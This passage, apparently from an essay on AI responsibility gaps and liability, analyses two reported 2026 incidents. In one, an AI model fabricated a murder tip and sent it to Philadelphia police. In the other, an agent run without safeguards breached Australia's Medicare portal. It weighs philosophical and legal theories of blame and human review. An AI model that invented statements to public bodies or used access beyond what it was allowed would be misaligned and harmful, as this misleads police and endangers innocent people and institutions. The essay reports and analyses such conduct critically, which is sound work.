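| Further days before it told the agency | 9 | At least 29 |
| Total | 81 | 84 |

The total delays are almost equal, but most of Anthropic's came before it noticed the incident, while OpenAI let much more time pass after it knew. Better monitoring would have helped most in Philadelphia. In Australia, a deadline for giving notice would have helped too. The GDPR, for example, generally requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. A similar rule in the US or Australia might not have applied, because neither incident is known to have exposed personal data.

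OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it after nine days, and Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

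*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government made the breach public that week and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. The government has since set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and gained support for an AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

In both incidents, the company that built the model was also running it, so there was no customer to share the blame. The companies admitted what had happened and changed some of their practices. Neither incident had a reviewer who could be blamed for approving the action, so both are good tests of theories about who is responsible when there is no such reviewer.

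### Whether the gap exists

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 article. He started from the view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have some control over it. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so it would be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. Society would have to either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

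Anyone who lets a model invent tasks on random live pages can foresee that some pages will have forms, and that real people will read what it submits. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted which sentences the model would send, or to which website. But a speeding driver can't predict whom he will hit either, and we blame him because he could foresee the kind of harm. The people who wrote the instructions had evidently considered what could go wrong, since they prohibited purchases and logins, but they left out forms. That looks like an ordinary oversight, and the organisation that made it can answer for it.

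The Medicare breach fits Matthias's argument better, because a question about medical spending does not obviously lead to a server's internal files. Even so, OpenAI chose to run the agent without its usual safeguards, which exist partly because nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do.

There may be a narrower gap in criminal law. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who typed the tip could face a charge. But no employee appears to have known about the tip at the time, and a prosecutor cannot charge a model, so there may be nobody who committed the offence.

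In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects Matthias's conclusion on broader grounds. He describes responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of technology. When something goes wrong, people ask for an explanation, demand changes and object to what happened, and they can do much of this without first finding one person who controlled everything. The Philadelphia police did these things. Anthropic explained what happened, changed its procedures and began modifying how it trains its models.

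Tigard is also willing to include the machine in this process. Retraining a model that invented a witness is a sensible response to the model, but it would do little for the victim's family. They might reasonably want an explanation or an apology from somebody who understood why the tip was wrong, and Anthropic can give them one.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges people who worry about responsibility gaps to explain more clearly when one occurs and why it would be so bad. In the police case, either somebody took an unreasonable risk, so there is no gap, or everybody took proper care and the tip was an accident. People accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. If the worry is that companies will become careless, a government can make them pay for accidents without deciding whom to blame.

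This argument is persuasive about moral blame, but deciding who is to blame helps only if somebody knows that an AI system acted. The police had an anonymous false tip in a spam folder for 81 days. They could not complain to Anthropic during that time, and probably never would have complained if Anthropic had not checked its records.

### Adding a person to blame

Requiring a person to approve every form before a model submits it could leave that person with the blame when the system fails. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a technological system, protecting its reputation and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Investigations and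 press coverage gave much attention to the operators' errors, although automated systems had given them confusing information.

In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver who was supposed to watch the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US accident investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually worked. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

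Vasquez's case shows that an approver can receive too much blame even when she is partly at fault. She had a chance to prevent the death, but the company should have expected her mistake, and only she faced criminal charges.

If Anthropic had hired a contractor to approve the forms and she had caught 13.6 per cent of the bad ones, the same rate as the testers in its study of coding agents, the tip would still have gone out about six times in seven. Anthropic would then have had a record of her approval. She might have done considerably better, since an invented statement about a murder is easier to recognise than a dangerous line of code. But she might also have seen hundreds of newsletter sign-ups and test searches first, and been under pressure to clear them quickly.

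How much blame she deserved would depend on what her screen had shown her, as with the loan officers who released the same wrong refusal. The same applies to Utah's named prescriber.

### What the person is there to do

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require human involvement without deciding what role the person should play, and they distinguish nine such roles. The table applies each one to the police tip.

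| Role | What a person in that role might have done |
|---|---|
| Correct errors | Noticed that the model had seen nothing and discarded the tip |
| Help the system withstand failures | Stopped the whole test when the form appeared |
| Give reasons | Explained why the tip was worth sending, which nobody could have done |
| Protect dignity | Objected to using a real killing as test material |
| Take responsibility | Answered to the police for the submission |
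| Stand in for human involvement or values | Let Anthropic show that a person had taken part |
| Slow the process down | Left time to notice the problem |
| Preserve a human job | Been employed to do the review |
| Connect the system with people | Given the police somebody to contact |

Only some of these roles would have kept the tip from the police. A person hired to take responsibility could do that job well without stopping any bad forms. The last role would also have been valuable, because with a name and telephone number the police could have asked about the tip in July.

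The roles can conflict. A reviewer who knows that she alone will take the blame may reject every form, including harmless ones that the test needs. If her job is to reassure outsiders that a person is involved, her employer has little reason to give her enough time to find mistakes. A rule requiring human review should therefore specify the reviewer's job, and whoever enforces the rule should check that the reviewer has the information and power to do that job.

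In this case, the simplest fix may have been for Anthropic to prohibit form submissions or run the test on copies of web pages, without involving a reviewer. It has since moved some evaluations offline. When a system does not need to take an action, a technical limit is better than approval because nobody has to recognise the one bad action among hundreds of good ones.

### Liability when nobody reviewed the output

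Companies usually cannot avoid civil liability just because no employee saw what their software produced. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the claim.

Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was, in the tribunal's words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

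The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so liability still depended on fault. But Moffatt did not have to identify a careless employee or show that anyone had approved the answer. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows how ordinary law can deal with a chatbot without treating it as a person.

US contract law reached a similar position much earlier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents, meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step, to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A federal law from 2000 also recognises such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind. A shop therefore can't escape a sale made through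 its website by proving that no employee was awake when the order was accepted.

The uniform act protects some customers against their own errors. A customer who mistakenly orders 100 shirts instead of 10 may be able to undo the order if the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She has to act promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. A confirmation page therefore matters legally, though the customer rather than the seller reviews the order there.

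Several more recent laws and proposals deal with AI specifically:

- **California** has barred one defence since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.
- **Rhode Island** legislators proposed a stricter rule in 2025. A developer could be liable for an injury to somebody who was not using its model if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime or a civil wrong such as negligence.
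- **The US Senate** received two quite different bills in 2025. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. The RISE Act would shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about them.
- **The EU** dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a revised law on defective products covers software. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not require an injured person to prove that the maker was careless.

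Of these, the RISE Act comes closest to making the reviewer mainly liable. That could be reasonable when a doctor can check the tool's recommendation, but not when the tool is useful because it finds what she cannot see. The California rule leaves more room to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm.

None of these rules would have helped the Philadelphia police much. They did not rely on the tip, so they lost nothing comparable to Moffatt's fare. Nobody made a contract or was injured by a defective product. Under the Rhode Island proposal, the police could argue that sending the tip would have been a crime if a person had done it, but they would still have to show an injury. Anthropic did not ratify the tip either, since it disowned the tip once it found out.

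Liability would matter more if false tips began reaching detectives, but the police would have to trace them to their source. Suppose one form in 100 produces a false tip that wastes $600 of police time. Checking a form costs the company $1 and stops 90 per cent of false tips, which saves an average of $5.40 in police time per form. But if the police can trace only one false tip in 20, the company expects to pay $30 for each one. Checking then saves the company 27 cents per form, so the company has no financial reason to spend the dollar. It would save money by checking once the police could trace nearly one false tip in five.

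A duty to report incidents would raise that share, but it could also make companies less willing to look for them. Judge Bybee's worry about companies that audit their contractors applies here. Anthropic would have had nothing to report if it had not gone through its records. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to keep and search logs, with outside checks. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

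### What the affected person is owed

People who object to automated decisions often ask for a right to have a human decide. The law professor Aziz Huq challenged this idea in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), finding that grounds such as accuracy and the chance to hear reasons did not support a general preference for human decision-makers. People, too, can be biased, and they may not be able to explain what led them to a decision. Huq instead proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, from a system that also respects fair procedure, privacy and equality.

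Cigna's refusals illustrate his argument. When a doctor signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds, the patient has formally received a human decision but would probably be better off with a more accurate list. A woman at a breast clinic may care more about whether her cancer is found than about how many people looked at the scan.

A score can be "calibrated" in the statistical sense and still fail many people. Even if OQ's credit score was accurate for her group, a bank that refused everyone in it would turn away about 86 good borrowers for every 14 bad ones. Each of the 86 may have a good reason why the score does not fit her case, and improving the statistical model would not necessarily give her a chance to explain it. Huq's broader standard could include that chance, but a person or system would then have to consider her reason properly.

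In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended human judgement on grounds other than accuracy. They argued that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror could one day be a defendant, and a doctor who refuses a treatment could later need it, but a model cannot go to prison or wait for an operation. On this view, people lose something when a model sentences them, even if it is right more often than a judge.

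Huq could reply that a defendant who is wrongly imprisoned gains little from knowing that the judge could in theory be wrongly imprisoned too. This reply is strong when the question is mainly factual, such as whether a scan shows cancer. It is weaker when the question is how much punishment someone deserves, because there may be no later result to show which answer was correct. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument also requires the judge to think about the other person's position. Cigna's medical directors could all become patients themselves, but that didn't help patients whose files they never opened.

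A right to a human decision would therefore be most useful for serious judgements of this kind, and only if the person deciding has to examine the case. For a routine loan or insurance claim, people gain more from knowing that software was involved, getting an explanation they can check, and having mistakes corrected reasonably quickly. That can include an appeal to a person, but the appeal will not add much if that person sees the same incomplete file.

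The police tip involved no automated decision about anybody. If a detective had read it and questioned a man who lived on the street, a person would have made the decision to question him. That would have satisfied a right to a human decision but not helped the man. He would have needed the police to learn that the tip was false, record this in the file and tell him if it had affected him. The police could do none of that until Anthropic told them, and 81 days is long enough for an innocent man to come under suspicion.

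Companies should therefore have to promptly notify the people and agencies their systems act on, even before they have finished investigating. An early notice will sometimes be wrong or incomplete, but the company can correct it. Those affected might also prefer to judge the impact themselves, as the police might when a company says a false statement about a murder had minimal impact. After earlier security incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar pressed Anthropic for its internal rules on when it must report an incident to those affected and to the government.

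### Governing and completing a task

In November 2026 AI companies argued publicly about handing much larger decisions to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and think humanity should do so in many cases. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

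Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported the same month that Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

A passenger who lets software steer has not given it the power to set speed limits or decide who may own a car. Requiring human approval for every turn of the wheel would be useless and possibly dangerous. Letting software clear a low-risk breast scan or renew a prescription can be similar, if a public body sets the conditions and can withdraw its approval.

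A task can become a way of governing when one system performs it for everyone. Refusing one loan is a task, but if every bank in a country used the same model and nobody could change its cut-off, the model would in effect determine who could borrow. A commander who lets software select targets may also think of this as a task, but deciding how many civilian deaths to accept is a policy decision. It matters whether people can still set the rule, see its results and change it, and these abilities are much of what advocates of meaningful human control want.

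Altman and Wang's position that people should stay in charge needs the same detail, because it could mean that a person examines each important decision or only that a company employs someone who can switch the system off. OpenAI had people who could switch off the agent that entered the Medicare portal, but it did not know what the agent had done.

Both of the summer's incidents were tasks by Amodei's definition, since nobody had asked an AI system to govern Philadelphia or Australia. But the agents acted on public institutions that had not agreed to take part and could not object because they did not know about it. Democratic control over AI would have to extend to such tasks, at least when a company runs them on someone else's systems.
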